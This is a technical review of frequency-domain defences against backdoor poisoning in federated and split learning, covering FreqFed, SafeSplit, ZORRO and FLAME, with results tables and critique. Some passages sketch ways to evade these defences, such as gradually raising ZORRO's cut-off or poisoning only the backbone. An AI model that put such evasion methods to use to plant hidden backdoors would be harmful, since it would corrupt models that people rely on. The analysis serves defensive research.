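| Task | Data | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten letters and digits | EMNIST | LeNet | 66,000 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | MNIST | Small convolutional network | 431,000 |
| Classifying photos | CIFAR-10 | Light ResNet-18 | 2.7 million |
| Predicting the next word | Reddit posts | LSTM | 20 million |
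| Detecting network intrusions | Traffic of household devices | GRU | 507,000 |
| Verifying speakers | TIMIT recordings | LSTM | 12 million |
| Classifying proteins and chemical compounds | PROTEINS, D&D, NCI1 | Five graph networks | 101,000 to 106,000 |

LSTMs and GRUs are types of recurrent network. Graph networks take in a set of linked points, such as the amino acids of a protein.

The share of malicious clients was 25% in the main word-prediction test, 30% in the main image tests, and 49% in the graph tests and the main tests of untargeted attacks. Fereidooni and colleagues also varied the share from 10% to 60% in separate series of tests. They do not state how many clients took part in a round, and their tables have no error bars.

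### Results against backdoors

These are the results on CIFAR-10, in percent. "Clean" means plain averaging with no attack.

| Backdoor | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FreqFed | Attack success, clean | Accuracy, FreqFed | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| Pixel pattern, 3DFed attack | 94.6 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Cars in front of a striped background | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
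| Unusual images ("edge cases") | 73.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Several pixel patterns at once | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Pixel pattern split among clients | 93.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

In every row, the defended model is almost indistinguishable from the clean one. Clean accuracy ranges from 76.4% to 92.2% on the same dataset, so comparisons between rows mean little. For the simple pixel pattern, the attack success rate also stayed at zero as the share of poisoned data in malicious clients increased.

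In the slides of their talk, Fereidooni and colleagues also report that the server rejected every malicious model and accepted every honest one in all 18 tests listed. This is a stronger claim than an attack success rate of zero, because a server can also keep a backdoor out by rejecting many honest models. However, some accuracies on the slides differ from those in the paper. Accuracy is 80.1% instead of 86.0% for the edge-case backdoor and 86.1% instead of 91.5% for several pixel patterns, although the figures for the undefended models are the same. These differences are unexplained, so it isn't clear that the perfect detection rates belong to the runs in the paper.

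The other tasks gave similar results. The Reddit backdoor was a hidden advertisement that made the model predict a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria tastes". Without a defence, the backdoor always worked, and the first of two attacks left the model's accuracy unchanged at 22.6%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed it. FreqFed lowered the success rate to zero for both this attack and the second, Neurotoxin, which plants the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change.

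The intrusion detector is meant to detect traffic from Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices. After the attack, it missed 98.5% of Mirai's packets. With FreqFed it missed none, and its accuracy was 98.3%, averaged over 12 types of device. In the speech tests, FreqFed reduced the attack success rate from 82–100% to zero, with accuracy at about 95% or 96%. The graph tests covered 15 combinations of dataset and network. Without a defense, attack success rates ranged from 65% to 100%. FreqFed reduced all of them to zero, and accuracy was at most 1.5 points below the clean level.

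The reported zeros are probably slightly too low. Fereidooni and colleagues explain that a clean model sometimes puts a triggered input in the attacker's class by mistake, which counts as a success for the attack. The graph tasks have only two classes, and the clean models were wrong on between 6% and 49% of the inputs. For their attack success rate to be exactly 0.0% in all 15 cases, almost none of those mistakes could have put a triggered input in the attacker's class. Perhaps the published figures leave out ordinary mistakes. It seems safest to read "0%" as "no higher than for a clean model", which would still be a very good result.

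In a comparison of FreqFed with nine other defences on three of the datasets, FoolsGold, DeepSight and FLAME also reduced the attack success rate to zero on all three.

### Untargeted attacks and the 50% limit

A backdoor defence could easily miss clients that only want to ruin the model, since their aim is different. Fereidooni and colleagues tested three such attacks with 49% malicious clients. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without a defence and then with FreqFed:

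| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels | 35.8 → 77.1 | 50.8 → 97.8 | 13.4 → 81.2 |
| Arbitrary updates | 31.2 → 77.0 | 55.4 → 98.2 | 23.1 → 81.2 |
| Optimised attack | 10.0 → 77.1 | 44.5 → 98.3 | 4.9 → 81.3 |

All nine results are within a percentage point of the accuracy without an attack. If 100 clients took part, 51 were honest and 49 malicious. If the malicious clients form one cluster, the clustering can leave only one honest client out of the majority, because leaving out two produces a tie. That makes the result impressive for attacks whose models resemble each other. Arbitrary updates are an easier case, because models that point in random directions are unlikely to form a large cluster.

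FreqFed stops protecting the global model when 50% of the clients are malicious, as expected of an algorithm that compares each client with the majority. Fereidooni and colleagues found this limit on images, text, speech, network traffic and graphs. Above 50%, FreqFed can do worse than plain averaging without a filter, because it may discard the honest models that averaging would include and build the global model entirely from malicious ones.

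Accepting this risk means the server doesn't have to hold clean data, choose a cut-off distance, or know the trigger or type of attack. The same procedure could therefore handle word prediction and protein graphs without changes. However, a server that admits anonymous clients has no good way to check the assumption.

### Honest clients with different data

The honest majority also has to end up in one cluster. Suppose each client has images from only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the honest clients therefore form ten equal clusters. If the malicious clients form an eleventh, it is the largest once they make up more than one eleventh (about 9%) of all clients.

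Fereidooni and colleagues say that FreqFed makes no assumptions about the clients' data, and they tested it in the extreme case where each client has only one class. Under an optimised untargeted attack, the global model still had an accuracy of about 75%. This is good evidence that the honest clients stayed in one group. If the server had accepted only the clients with pictures of cats, the model would have learned to label every picture "cat", with an accuracy of about 10%.

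The FreqFed experiments also included malicious clients that coordinate to form a tight cluster, again with each honest client holding data from one class. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 60.6% of the time with 10% malicious clients and 100% of the time with 30% or more. With FreqFed, it never succeeded with up to 49% malicious clients, whether training started from random weights or a pretrained model.

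FreqFed argues that honest clients all strengthen the same objective and so move in a similar direction, while malicious clients add a completely new behaviour. This is plausible, but surprising for clients that share no classes, since a client with only cats would be expected to push the model towards "cat" and a client with only ships towards "ship". How long each client trains between rounds probably matters a lot, because short training leaves all honest models close to their common starting point, but the paper doesn't report this.

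The tests on Reddit and TIMIT are reassuring because the differences between clients were natural. Each client was one Reddit user or one speaker, and people differ in how they write and sound. But in each test, all clients had the same task. A hospital whose scanner produces unusual images, or a phone used in a language that few other clients use, could still fall outside the largest cluster. The server would then reject an honest client whose data may be especially useful.

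### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how the server compares models can try to pass the comparison. Fereidooni and colleagues tested this under two assumptions, with 25% malicious clients. In one test the attacker knew the honest clients' models, which they consider unrealistic. In the other he had to estimate an honest model from his own clean data. These are the results in percent:

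| What the attacker knew | Data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FreqFed | Accuracy, FreqFed | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest models | MNIST | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Honest models | CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| Only his own data | MNIST | 93.8 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Only his own data | CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 86.5 |

The backdoors worked when there was no defence, so the zeros are real successes for FreqFed. These are the most convincing of the adaptive tests, but they cover only one compromise between the strength of the backdoor and its concealment. Testing a series of compromises would have shown whether the attacker loses the backdoor before getting past the filter.

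The test of a backdoor confined to high frequencies, described earlier, is much weaker evidence. The attack success rate was already 0% without any defence, so there was no working backdoor to detect, although Fereidooni and colleagues call the test a success for FreqFed. FreqFed raised ordinary accuracy on MNIST from 83.9% to 96.6%, probably because the server rejected models that the failed attack had damaged. It hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10.

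Fereidooni and colleagues add that the server would catch this attacker anyway, because the inverse transform is only approximate. But the DCT is invertible, as their background section says, so the only errors come from rounding. For a large model in single precision, these should be around a millionth of the length of the weight vector or less. An update one fiftieth as long as the weights is about 20,000 times larger than that, so rounding errors could not make a model stand out among honest clients. Using different scale factors for the transform and its inverse would cause large errors, but that would be a programming mistake.

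In the talk, Fereidooni and colleagues again say that one advantage of the frequency transform is that attackers cannot adapt to it precisely. But the DCT is exact, linear and public, and an attacker can compute it as easily as the server can, so any protection has to come from differences between honest and malicious models.

FreqFed also succeeded against the triggers mentioned earlier that are spread over all image frequencies, whether malicious clients poisoned 10% or all of their data. An appendix to the extended version of the paper describes an attack that adjusts itself automatically to the defence. Fereidooni and colleagues report that it had a 0% success rate with up to 49% malicious clients, whether or not the attacker knew the defence. The appendix has no table of results or accuracies, and the only indication of the task is a closing remark about graph networks.

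### Larger models

The largest model in these experiments has 20 million weights, which was small for a language model even in 2023. The calculations would scale to larger models. A model with 7 billion weights fills a square matrix with about 83,700 rows, and the low-frequency triangle has about 875 million coefficients. In single precision, these take up 3.5 gigabytes per client, which is a heavy but manageable load for the server.

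It is unclear from this evidence whether honest and malicious clients would still separate. The later methods GraCeFul and ProtegoFed use the DCT to find poisoned data for language models, but they transform the gradients of individual training examples from a single layer, so their results provide little evidence about comparing whole models. Fine-tuning also changes what the server compares, because clients that train a large pretrained model often send only small added matrices, such as those of LoRA. The lists would then no longer consist mostly of a shared global model, and the cosine distances would behave more like those between updates than those in the FreqFed experiments.

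## Comparing a model with earlier checkpoints in split learning

FreqFed compares models that all started from the same weights. In split learning, clients train one after another, so their models never start from the same weights. Rieger and colleagues point out that even two clients with identical data would produce different updates.

The server needs to check the model for backdoors after each client's turn, rather than waiting until the end of the round. If it discovers at the end that client 3 planted a backdoor, it also has to discard the work of all later clients, because they built on the poisoned model. It could repeat the round without client 3, but the attacker could then use another client that behaved well the first time.

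Comparison is still possible because all the checkpoints belong to one training run, so the neurons keep their numbering. The defences SafeSplit and ZORRO use this to compare each update with those of recent turns. *SecureSplit* avoids the problem because its clients train in parallel. Pegoraro, Rieger and Sadeghi worked on FreqFed, SafeSplit and ZORRO, so these are not independent confirmations of the idea.

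Both defences rely on the argument that a backdoor contradicts what earlier honest clients taught the model, so planting it takes large changes. This is a reason to expect a large update, but not to expect it at any particular frequency. To support the claim that the change is mostly at low frequencies, their papers cite research on spectral bias, which concerns the function the model learns and not its weights.

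### SafeSplit

SafeSplit runs on the server and inspects the backbone, which in the ResNet-18 experiments contains 99.9% of the model's weights. With $N$ clients, the server keeps the last $N$ backbones. After each turn it computes the low-frequency part of every update,

$$S_t = \mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1})$$

and the straight-line distance between every pair. A backbone's frequency score is the sum of its distances to the nearest $N/2 + 1$ others. Leaving out the more distant ones prevents an attacker from raising honest clients' scores with a few extreme models.

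An implementation should subtract the checkpoint from which the client started, which is not always $B_{t-1}$. If the server rejected $B_{t-1}$ because it contained a backdoor and went back to an older checkpoint, the next honest client starts from that older checkpoint. Subtracting $B_{t-1}$ would then make the honest update include the removal of the backdoor, which could look as suspicious as its insertion.

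The second test, the rotational distance, is meant to capture the direction of training. The server arranges the weights in a matrix, averages each row and column, and multiplies the weights by these averages to get two coordinates per weight. It then measures how far the angles of the resulting points have turned since the previous backbone.

From the description, the multiplication seems to be entry by entry. In that case, a weight $w$ in a row with average $r$ and a column with average $c$ becomes the point $(wr, wc)$. The point's angle depends only on $r$, $c$ and at most the sign of $w$, because the size of $w$ cancels out. The row and column averages contain the same information as the first column and first row of the DCT coefficients. The two tests may therefore overlap more than Rieger and colleagues suggest when they call one "static" and the other "dynamic".

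For each test, the server lists the $N/2 + 1$ backbones with the lowest scores. It then goes back from the newest backbone until it finds one on both lists, and the next client continues from there. With ten clients, each list has six entries, so at least two backbones are on both and the search always succeeds. However, four of the ten backbones fail each test even when every client is honest. If honest clients were ranked at random, the newest backbone would pass both tests 36% of the time if the tests were independent and 60% of the time if they always agreed.

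These are the main results in percent, with two malicious clients out of ten:

| Data and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars in front of stripes | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, coloured patch | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST, patch | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, patch | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
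| CIFAR-100, patch | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| German traffic signs, patch | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

SafeSplit stopped every backdoor but lowered accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 66.6%, a drop that Rieger and colleagues do not consider significant. Under the attack with striped backgrounds, accuracy was 62.7%, 6.6 points below the clean model. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that SafeSplit skipped the work of honest clients.

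Rieger and colleagues also let FreqFed go back to earlier checkpoints, as SafeSplit does, and tested it on CIFAR-10 with more uneven data. FreqFed did not stop the backdoor, while SafeSplit did.

The SafeSplit paper tested attackers who added a penalty to their training to keep the frequency score, the rotational distance or both close to those of a benign model. None of these attacks succeeded against SafeSplit. One explanation in the paper is that small changes to the low frequencies can cause large changes in the weights, but this can't be right for an orthonormal DCT, which preserves lengths. The paper also gives a more convincing explanation, that the attacker has to trade the strength of the backdoor against its concealment.

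SafeSplit still requires an honest majority. The gap between honest and malicious scores also narrows as the model's accuracy levels off, so Rieger and colleagues recommend stopping training at that point. That would be difficult for a service that keeps learning from its users, such as a phone keyboard.

### ZORRO's risk score

ZORRO moves the check to the clients and inspects the parts they hold, the head and tail. Each client receives $k = 3$ earlier models, the update that produced each one, and a pointer to the model it should continue from. After training, it has four models to score. For each update $U$, packed into a square of side $N$, the risk score is

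$$s = \sum_{i+j < N/2} \left| \mathrm{DCT}(U)_{ij} \right|$$

This is the sum of the absolute values of the low-frequency coefficients. A large score means a large change, whatever its direction.

The client then multiplies the newest model's score by $\beta = 0.7$, which favours the latest work, and divides the oldest model's score by $\beta$, so that old models leave the list. It removes the model with the highest adjusted score and points the next client to the one with the lowest.

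Two rounds show how this works:

| | Oldest | Second | Third | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round, scores | 10 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Ordinary round, adjusted | 14.3 | 9 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Suspicious round, scores | 10 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Suspicious round, adjusted | 14.3 | 9 | 9 | 21 |

In the ordinary round, the client removes the oldest model, and the next client continues from the new one, even though its unadjusted score was the highest. In the suspicious round, the client removes the new model and keeps the three older ones on the list, and the next client continues from one of the models with a score of 9.

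With these three older models, a new model's adjusted score is the lowest if its original score is below 9/0.7, or about 12.9. The client removes the new model if its original score is above 14.3/0.7, or about 20.4. Between these limits, the model stays on the list, but the next client doesn't train from it. A model with an original score of 18 would probably be removed one turn later, when it no longer gets the discount for the newest model.

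Sheybani and colleagues say that ZORRO makes no assumption about the share of malicious clients. Each turn adds one model to the list and removes one, so they argue that a benign model always remains if the list starts with one and clients always remove new poisoned models. This is an advantage over a majority vote, but it depends on poisoned models having higher scores.

A group of malicious clients could also raise the limit gradually. Suppose three of them train in a row, and each produces a model with a score of 12.5. All three models pass and replace the three older models on the list. The limit for the next model then rises from 12.9 to 17.9. Sheybani and colleagues tested other adaptive attacks, but not this one.

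### Making clients run the check honestly

A malicious client could run the check and lie about the result. To prevent this, ZORRO requires a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol in which one party convinces another that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing the numbers. The client has to prove that:

1. the models it scored match the hashes on record;
2. the DCT coefficients it used belong to those models;
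3. it computed the scores correctly from these coefficients;
4. it removed the model with the highest adjusted score and pointed to the one with the lowest.

Both the server and the next client verify the proof, because the next client might be an accomplice. The server learns whether the check was correct, but never sees the head or tail. The next client compares the models it receives with the hashes, so an attacker can't score a harmless model and pass on a poisoned one.

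The proof doesn't verify how the client trained. An attacker can still poison his model, but he must then run the check on it. If he refuses or cheats, the proof fails and identifies him.

Computing the DCT inside the proof would be expensive. For a million weights, it requires multiplying 1,000 by 1,000 matrices twice, or about two billion multiplications, each of which the proof would have to cover. ZORRO instead lets the client compute the coefficients $D$ outside the proof and then tests them with a random vector $r$ from the verifier:

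$$D\,r = C\,\bigl(W\,(C^\top r)\bigr)$$

If $D = CWC^\top$, the two sides are equal for every $r$. Each step multiplies a matrix by a vector, so one test needs about four million multiplications. Sheybani and colleagues found this method roughly 100 times faster than computing the DCT inside the proof.

The vector $r$ must be random, as the earlier 2 by 2 matrix with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and coefficients 5, 1, 2, 0 shows. Suppose a client changes the coefficient 2 to 1 to lower its score. With $r = (1, 0)$, the left side of the equation is (5, 1) and the right side is (5, 2), so the test detects the change. With $r = (0, 1)$, both sides are (1, 0), so the test misses it. A test with a random vector of zeros and ones misses a false matrix at most half the time, so 20 independent tests all miss it less than one time in a million. The client must commit to its coefficients before it learns $r$,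 or it could choose an error that passes.

The printed proof differs from the scoring algorithm in two ways. It scores models instead of updates, although the text says that the client also proves each update is the difference between two models. The distinction matters because the size of a whole model changes little from one turn to the next. The proof also doesn't multiply the newest score by $\beta$ when finding the highest score. Both rules give the same results in the examples above, but the proof's rule would remove a new model with a score of 18 from the list, while the algorithm's would keep it.

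Sheybani and colleagues report less than 10 seconds of overhead for a client with a million parameters. They measured this on a server with up to 100 threads, so it doesn't show how long a phone would take. Communication stayed below 200 megabytes for up to ten million parameters. The highest memory use was 943 megabytes, for a client with about 419,000 parameters. Ordinary split learning with the same type of network used 860 megabytes on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer.

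### Results

The standard experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 with ten clients. Two of the clients were malicious and poisoned 75% of their data. Training began from a model already trained for three rounds without an attack. The table below gives averages over three runs, in percent. "Clean" means training without an attack. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet experiments used 100 clients.

| Data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ZORRO | Attack success, clean | Accuracy, ZORRO | Accuracy, clean |
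|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| MNIST | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Forest cover (a table of tree data) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |

The abstract's claim of an attack success rate below 6% is true of every row except MNIST. One of the three MNIST runs reached 100%, even though ZORRO had removed every poisoned model. Sheybani and colleagues suspected that the white patch made a clean model misclassify images, because the edges of MNIST images are always black. They trained three models without any attack and found that each gave the same digit for every image with the patch, but the digit differed between models. Their explanation is plausible, and would mean that the clean model in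 the 100% run happened to give the attacker's digit.

ZORRO also worked with five other networks on CIFAR-10, where attack success rates were between 2.2% and 5.6%. For two of these networks, clients removed a poisoned model in only 55% of the turns in which the list contained one. The attack still failed, which is possible because a poisoned model can stay on the list without becoming the next starting point.

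Another series of tests compared ZORRO with a frequency analysis adapted from SafeSplit. The adapted analysis left an attack success rate of 12.2% and an accuracy of 61.5%. These results are weak evidence of how well SafeSplit itself works, because the adapted version compared only the models on ZORRO's short list and did not use the rotational distance.

Sheybani and colleagues also tried attacks designed to avoid detection. Disguising the update with noise gave the highest attack success rate, 6.2%, slightly above the figure in the abstract. An attack meant to keep the low-frequency change small gave exactly the same results as the ordinary attack, including a removal rate of 94.66%. One would expect such an attack to escape removal more often, so the constraint may have been too weak to change much.

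A more worrying possibility is an attack through the backbone. ZORRO scores only the head and tail, which in the ResNet-18 experiments contain 14,666 weights, or 0.13% of the model. A malicious client could leave these weights unchanged, which gives a risk score of zero, and send the server gradients that train the backdoor into the backbone. The reported tests do not include this attack, so it is not known whether it would work. The natural remedy is to also run a server-side check such as SafeSplit, and Sheybani and colleagues describe the two kinds of defence as complementary.

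### Honest clients with large updates

The risk score can't distinguish a harmful change from a useful one of the same size. Reversing an update, so that every increase becomes a decrease, doesn't change its score. If the client with a score of 30 in the example were honest but had unusual data or had trained for longer, ZORRO would still remove its model. The client would probably score high again on its next turn, so the final model might never learn from its data.

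The evidence on non-IID data is encouraging but not conclusive. Sheybani and colleagues varied the iid rate, as in the FreqFed tests. At 0.4, the lowest iid rate they tested, the attack success rate was 2.8% with ZORRO and 58.4% without a defence. Accuracy with ZORRO was only 36.2%, but an ideal defence that knew which clients were malicious did no better, so ZORRO can't have rejected much useful work in this test.

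However, all the clients in these experiments had equally unusual data. Their updates were probably of similar size, so no honest client would have stood out. A harder test would put one client with very different data, or ten times as much data, among nine ordinary ones. SafeSplit's tests have the same limitation and use no rate below 0.6.

The method also needs a benign model to start from, which the standard experiment provides through pretraining. Without one, Sheybani and colleagues have every client train for one round from the same random weights, so for this round only, split learning has a group of models with a common start. The list temporarily grows to include all these models, and the last client selects the one with the lowest risk score. This selection works if at least one honest client has a lower score than every malicious one, so it doesn't require an honest majority.

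This extra round worked in every experiment, including those in which malicious clients trained first. The attack success rate was about the same as with a pretrained model. ZORRO usually kept the rate low without the extra round too, but Sheybani and colleagues consider the round critical when attackers train first.

### What the ablations vary

The results depend heavily on $\beta$, which in effect sets a cut-off for the size of an update. At 0.5, the attack success rate rose to 34.9%, because a new model could pass with a score up to twice the lowest on the list. At 1.0, no attack succeeded, but accuracy fell to 23.6%. Clients always continued from the model with the smallest update, which was rarely the latest one, so training hardly progressed. These were the only values tested besides 0.7, and the best value may differ for other tasks or more varied clients.

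The length of the list matters less, as long as it isn't too short. With one earlier model, the attack success rate was 35.4%. With two, the final model had the same accuracy and attack success rate as under the ideal defence, and did slightly better than with the recommended three. Long lists made clients return to old models more often, and with 40 earlier models accuracy fell to 59.0%.

Sheybani and colleagues also replaced the sum of absolute values with other measures:

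| Measure of the low-frequency update | Attack success | Accuracy | Poisoned models removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 3.2% | 73.5% | 94.7% |
| Euclidean length | 2.7% | 73.4% | 95.0% |
| Cosine distance | 80.4% | 71.0% | 31.1% |

The Euclidean length worked about as well as the sum of absolute values. The cosine distance, which ignores the size of an update, did no better than having no defence. The defence therefore seems to detect the attack by the size of the update. None of the ablations removes the DCT, so it is unclear whether the size of the update computed directly from the weights would have worked just as well.

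## Whether the transform adds anything to comparing the weights directly

A server that has every client's weights could compare them directly. An orthonormal DCT preserves the angle between any two models, so if FreqFed kept every coefficient, it would get the same cosine distances as from the raw weights, apart from rounding. HDBSCAN uses only those distances, so it would form the same groups, and the server would reject the same clients. The transform can change the result only because FreqFed then discards about seven eighths of the coefficients.

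Huang and Yang conclude that because the transform preserves geometry, FreqFed brings no significant improvement over clustering the raw weights, which is the approach Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) take in *FLAME*. That doesn't quite follow, because discarding coefficients can change the geometry. Huang and Yang also left FLAME out of their experiments, so they didn't test this conclusion.

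### Keeping one coefficient in eight

If the differences between clients' models point in random directions relative to the cosine waves, keeping only the low-frequency triangle works like a random projection, a standard way to shorten long lists of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. The error in those distances depends mainly on how many numbers are kept, and hardly at all on the lists' original length.

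For the light ResNet-18, with $n \approx 2.7$ million weights, $k = 339{,}076$ coefficients remain. The cosine between two unrelated updates then typically shifts by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - k/n}{k}} \approx 0.0016$$

or roughly 0.002. This is a calculation that rests on the assumption of random directions, and nobody has measured the shift in FreqFed's experiments.

FreqFed compares full weights, whose cosine distances can be much smaller than 0.002, but the shift shrinks along with them. Under the same assumption, all the distances change by the same factor, to within about 0.2%. A common factor does not affect HDBSCAN's clustering. In the earlier example with five clients, the closest malicious model was about four times as far from an honest one as the honest ones were from each other, so a 0.2% error would not matter. Even for the small LeNet with 66,000 weights, the error is only about 1.4%.

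In this case, FreqFed would reject practically the same clients as a defence that clusters raw weights with the same settings. Its lists would be shorter, so each comparison would take about an eighth of the computation once the server has computed the transforms. Any random eighth of the coefficients would work equally well.

Discarding coefficients also leaves seven eighths of the dimensions unchecked by the server, and an attacker could try to exploit them. The attacker who tried this in FreqFed's test lost the backdoor, but that was one crude attempt.

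### When the low frequencies would help

The triangle improves detection if the backdoor's changes are more low-frequency than the differences between honest clients. Let $h$ be the squared distance between two honest models and $s$ the amount that a backdoor adds to it. Suppose the triangle contains a share $a$ of the backdoor's part and a share $b$ of the honest part. The squared distance from an honest model to a malicious one, divided by that between two honest ones, is then

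$$\frac{bh + as}{bh} = 1 + \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s}{h}$$

For raw weights, the ratio is $1 + s/h$, which is 1.5 if $s$ is half of $h$. With $a = 25\%$ and $b = 12.5\%$, the triangle raises the ratio to 2, making the malicious model easier to spot. If $a$ is instead $6.25\%$, the triangle lowers the ratio to 1.25.

If the triangle holds 80% of the backdoor's changes and 80% of the honest differences, $a/b$ is 1 and the transform adds nothing to comparing the weights directly. Hidden neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect $a$ to exceed $b$ in fully connected layers. $a$ could exceed $b$ in image filters, but a filter that has learned to respond to a sharp-edged patch might equally well push the ratio below 1.

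### Sums of absolute values

Some measures do depend on the choice of basis, even if the defender keeps every coefficient. ZORRO's risk score, a sum of absolute values, is one of them. Take two updates of four weights, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Both have a Euclidean length of 2, before and after the transform. The sums of absolute values are another matter:

| Update | Sum over the weights | Sum over the coefficients |
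|---|---|---|
| One large change (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 3.85 |
| Four equal changes (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |

The sum for the four equal changes is twice the sum for the single large change when computed on the weights, and the reverse is true when computed on the cosine coefficients. A defence that ranks updates by this sum can therefore reach different decisions after the transform.

The effect may be small in a large model. If the coefficients of an update look like independent draws from a normal distribution, their sum of absolute values is almost proportional to their Euclidean length, so both measures rank the clients similarly. This would explain why ZORRO worked about as well with either measure.

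### FLAME, or clustering without a transform

FLAME is the natural comparison for FreqFed, since it also applies HDBSCAN to cosine distances between whole models. Three of its authors, Rieger, Fereidooni and Sadeghi, later worked on FreqFed. In each round, the FLAME server does the following:

1. It flattens each client's weights into a list and computes the cosine distance between every pair.
2. It has HDBSCAN look for one cluster that contains more than half of the clients, and rejects everyone outside it.
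3. It measures how far each client's model has moved from the global model and takes the median $S$ of these distances. If an accepted update is longer than $S$, the server scales it down to length $S$.
4. It averages the accepted models and adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of $\lambda S$.

The filter checks for models that point in an unusual direction, clipping limits attackers who enlarge their updates, and the noise is meant to remove any backdoor that remains after both.

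Nguyen and colleagues report the HDBSCAN settings they use in FLAME, but FreqFed does not report its own. FLAME's settings require a cluster to contain a majority of the clients, which avoids the problem with small groups. In the five-client example, these settings accept A, B and C and treat D and E as outliers.

The constant $\lambda$ is only 0.001 for the image and text models and 0.01 for network traffic, but the server adds noise to every weight. For a model with 2.7 million weights, the noise as a whole is about 1.6 times as long as the median update. Nguyen and colleagues derive the noise level from differential privacy, which uses noise to limit how much one record can change the probability of any result. Apart from a small allowance, the limit is a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon$ to 3,705 for images, and a factor of $e^{3705}$ is no limit in practice. The case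 for the noise therefore rests on their experiments.

One of these experiments separates the three components. It used network traffic, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy, in percent:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
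| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

At the lowest noise level, the attack always worked with noise alone and never worked once a filter comparing raw weights was added, so the transform was not needed to stop the backdoor in this case.

The filter did less well elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues report how many of the rejected models were malicious and how many of the accepted ones were honest, under the names "true positive rate" and "true negative rate", which normally mean something else:

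| Data | Rejected models that were malicious | Accepted models that were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Network traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

FLAME rejects many benign models. On Reddit and CIFAR-10, more than three quarters of the models it rejected were benign. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the models it accepted were malicious, but the attack success rate was still 0%, so clipping and noise must have neutralized them.

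This doesn't show that the transform is needed, because the distances between raw weights evidently contained enough information to separate the clients, and the original clustering failed to use it. Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of FLAME that keeps the clients' models secret from the servers. It replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, a simpler algorithm that is easier to run on encrypted data, and it rejected every malicious model on CIFAR-10. The choice of clustering algorithm matters elsewhere too. When Nguyen and colleagues combined k-means with fixed amounts of clipping and noise, 51.9% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded, compared with none for FLAME.

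A cleverer attack always succeeded when the filter was the only defense. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, and gave each malicious client a random share of poisoned data between 5% and 20%. This was meant to fill the gap between honest and malicious models so that the clustering would merge them. The reported rates imply that, with the filter alone, the server accepted all 80 malicious models and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. Adding clipping and noise reduced the attack success rate to zero.

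FreqFed has no clipping or noise as a backup. Fereidooni and colleagues do not report testing it with such a mixture of poisoning rates. If the triangle acts like a random projection, this attack should also defeat FreqFed, at least with similar clustering settings.

### FreqFed's own comparison with FLAME

Fereidooni and colleagues compare the two defences on several tasks. In the backdoor tests, which had 25% malicious clients, both reduced the attack success rate to zero, so only accuracy distinguishes them. The other two are the untargeted attacks from before, with 49% malicious clients. All figures are accuracies in percent:

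| Attack | Data | FLAME | FreqFed | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Backdoor | Reddit | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Backdoor | Network traffic | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Scrambled labels | CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| Scrambled labels | MNIST | 64.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| Scrambled labels | EMNIST | 61.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Optimised attack | CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
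| Optimised attack | MNIST | 69.3 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Optimised attack | EMNIST | 54.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |

The backdoor results provide little evidence about whether the transform helps. FreqFed leads FLAME by at most 0.9 points, and FLAME adds noise to the model in every round, which can easily lower accuracy by that much.

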